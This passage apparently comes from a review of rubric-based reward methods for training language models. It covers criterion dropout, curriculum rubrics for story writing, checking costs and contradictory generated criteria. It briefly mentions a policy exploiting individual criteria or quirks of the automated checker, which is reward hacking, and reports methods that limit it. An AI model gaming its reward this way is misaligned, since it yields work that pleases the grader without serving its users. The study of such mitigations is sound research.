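| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half hidden | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but barely raised the peak. Training on the full science rubric and stopping at the right moment would have produced a better model than training with dropout and continuing. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse result than hiding none. Almost every result comes from a single training run.

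The method mainly addresses the checker's mistakes. In science, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and the stronger grader rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. Dropout can't add a condition that the rubric lacks. The tests used rubrics too, though different ones, so they could miss faults that rubrics tend to overlook. Xia and colleagues ran a more independent test on the GPQA questions, where hiding half the criteria raised accuracy from 40.7% to 45.0%, about half as much as balancing the dimensions did.

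Dropout is less effective when several criteria are nearly the same. If three criteria reward the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, at least one remains 87.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together. This raised the stronger grader's score in all six comparisons they tabulate, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But they ran the setting with the largest gain twice with each method, and ordinary dropout did better in the earlier pair of runs.

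In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) instead changed the target in a planned order while training Qwen3-4B to write stories. They started with one criterion and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion always carries half the weight, and the earlier ones split the rest. A frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of stories on each criterion, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

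The researchers chose the interval after training models on single criteria, such as plot coherence. The score on the chosen criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell. Adding a criterion at that point redirects the policy before further gains on the first criterion make the rest of the story worse.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than most rubric studies offer, because people judged the stories. The trained model's stories were also less repetitive, as measured by a count of repeated word sequences that played no part in the reward. The repetition score was 11.5 for the original model, 13.6 after training with an ordinary rubric reward and 7.5 after the curriculum.

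GPT-5.2, rather than the annotators, compared the curriculum with other training methods, using a benchmark called FictionBench. The table shows how often it chose each trained model's stories over the original model's.

| Training | Scores for single stories | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Criteria added one by one | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Comparing stories in pairs contributed much more than adding the criteria gradually. The order of the criteria also mattered. On another writing benchmark, win rates against the original model ranged from 51% to 72% across three random orders.

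On medical questions, most of the gain over an ordinary rubric reward came from the curriculum. The ordinary reward raised the HealthBench score by 8.3%, while the curriculum raised it by 13.4% with single scores and 14.6% with pairwise comparisons. However, Motwani and colleagues had drawn their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so this is not an independent test. The method limits how long a policy can exploit any one criterion or any one quirk of the checker, but someone still has to think of the criteria.

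### What longer lists cost

Some of these methods need far more checking than others. Dropout needs no extra calls to the checker, because the checker already grades the whole list at once. Rezaei and colleagues' method makes eight comparisons each time a prompt comes up, or about 36,000 over three passes through the 1,500 everyday prompts. It also lengthens the average list for those prompts from about 10 criteria to 18.

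Pairwise comparison requires even more computation. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so with 13 criteria each prompt needs 364 comparisons, whereas an ordinary checker would grade the eight stories in eight calls. Motwani and colleagues suggest holding tournaments among the answers instead of comparing every pair.

People also have to maintain the rules, and Ebcioğlu found that large sets became very complex. He recommended grouping rules by subject, like the chapters of a music treatise, and replacing long runs of similar rules with a compact table.

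Longer lists of rules are also more likely to contain contradictions. One medical question in Yang and colleagues' training data is at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A useful answer takes one sentence, but the generated rubric has 16 criteria. One criterion requires a brief, direct statement of the age range. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and at least two uses each of two technical names for the injury.

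A good short answer fails several of these criteria, and none of the five methods is designed to find and delete such criteria. Adding criteria leaves the bad ones in place, and dropout hides good and bad ones alike. Grouping can make the problem worse, because an answer that fails one bad criterion loses the credit for every criterion in that group.
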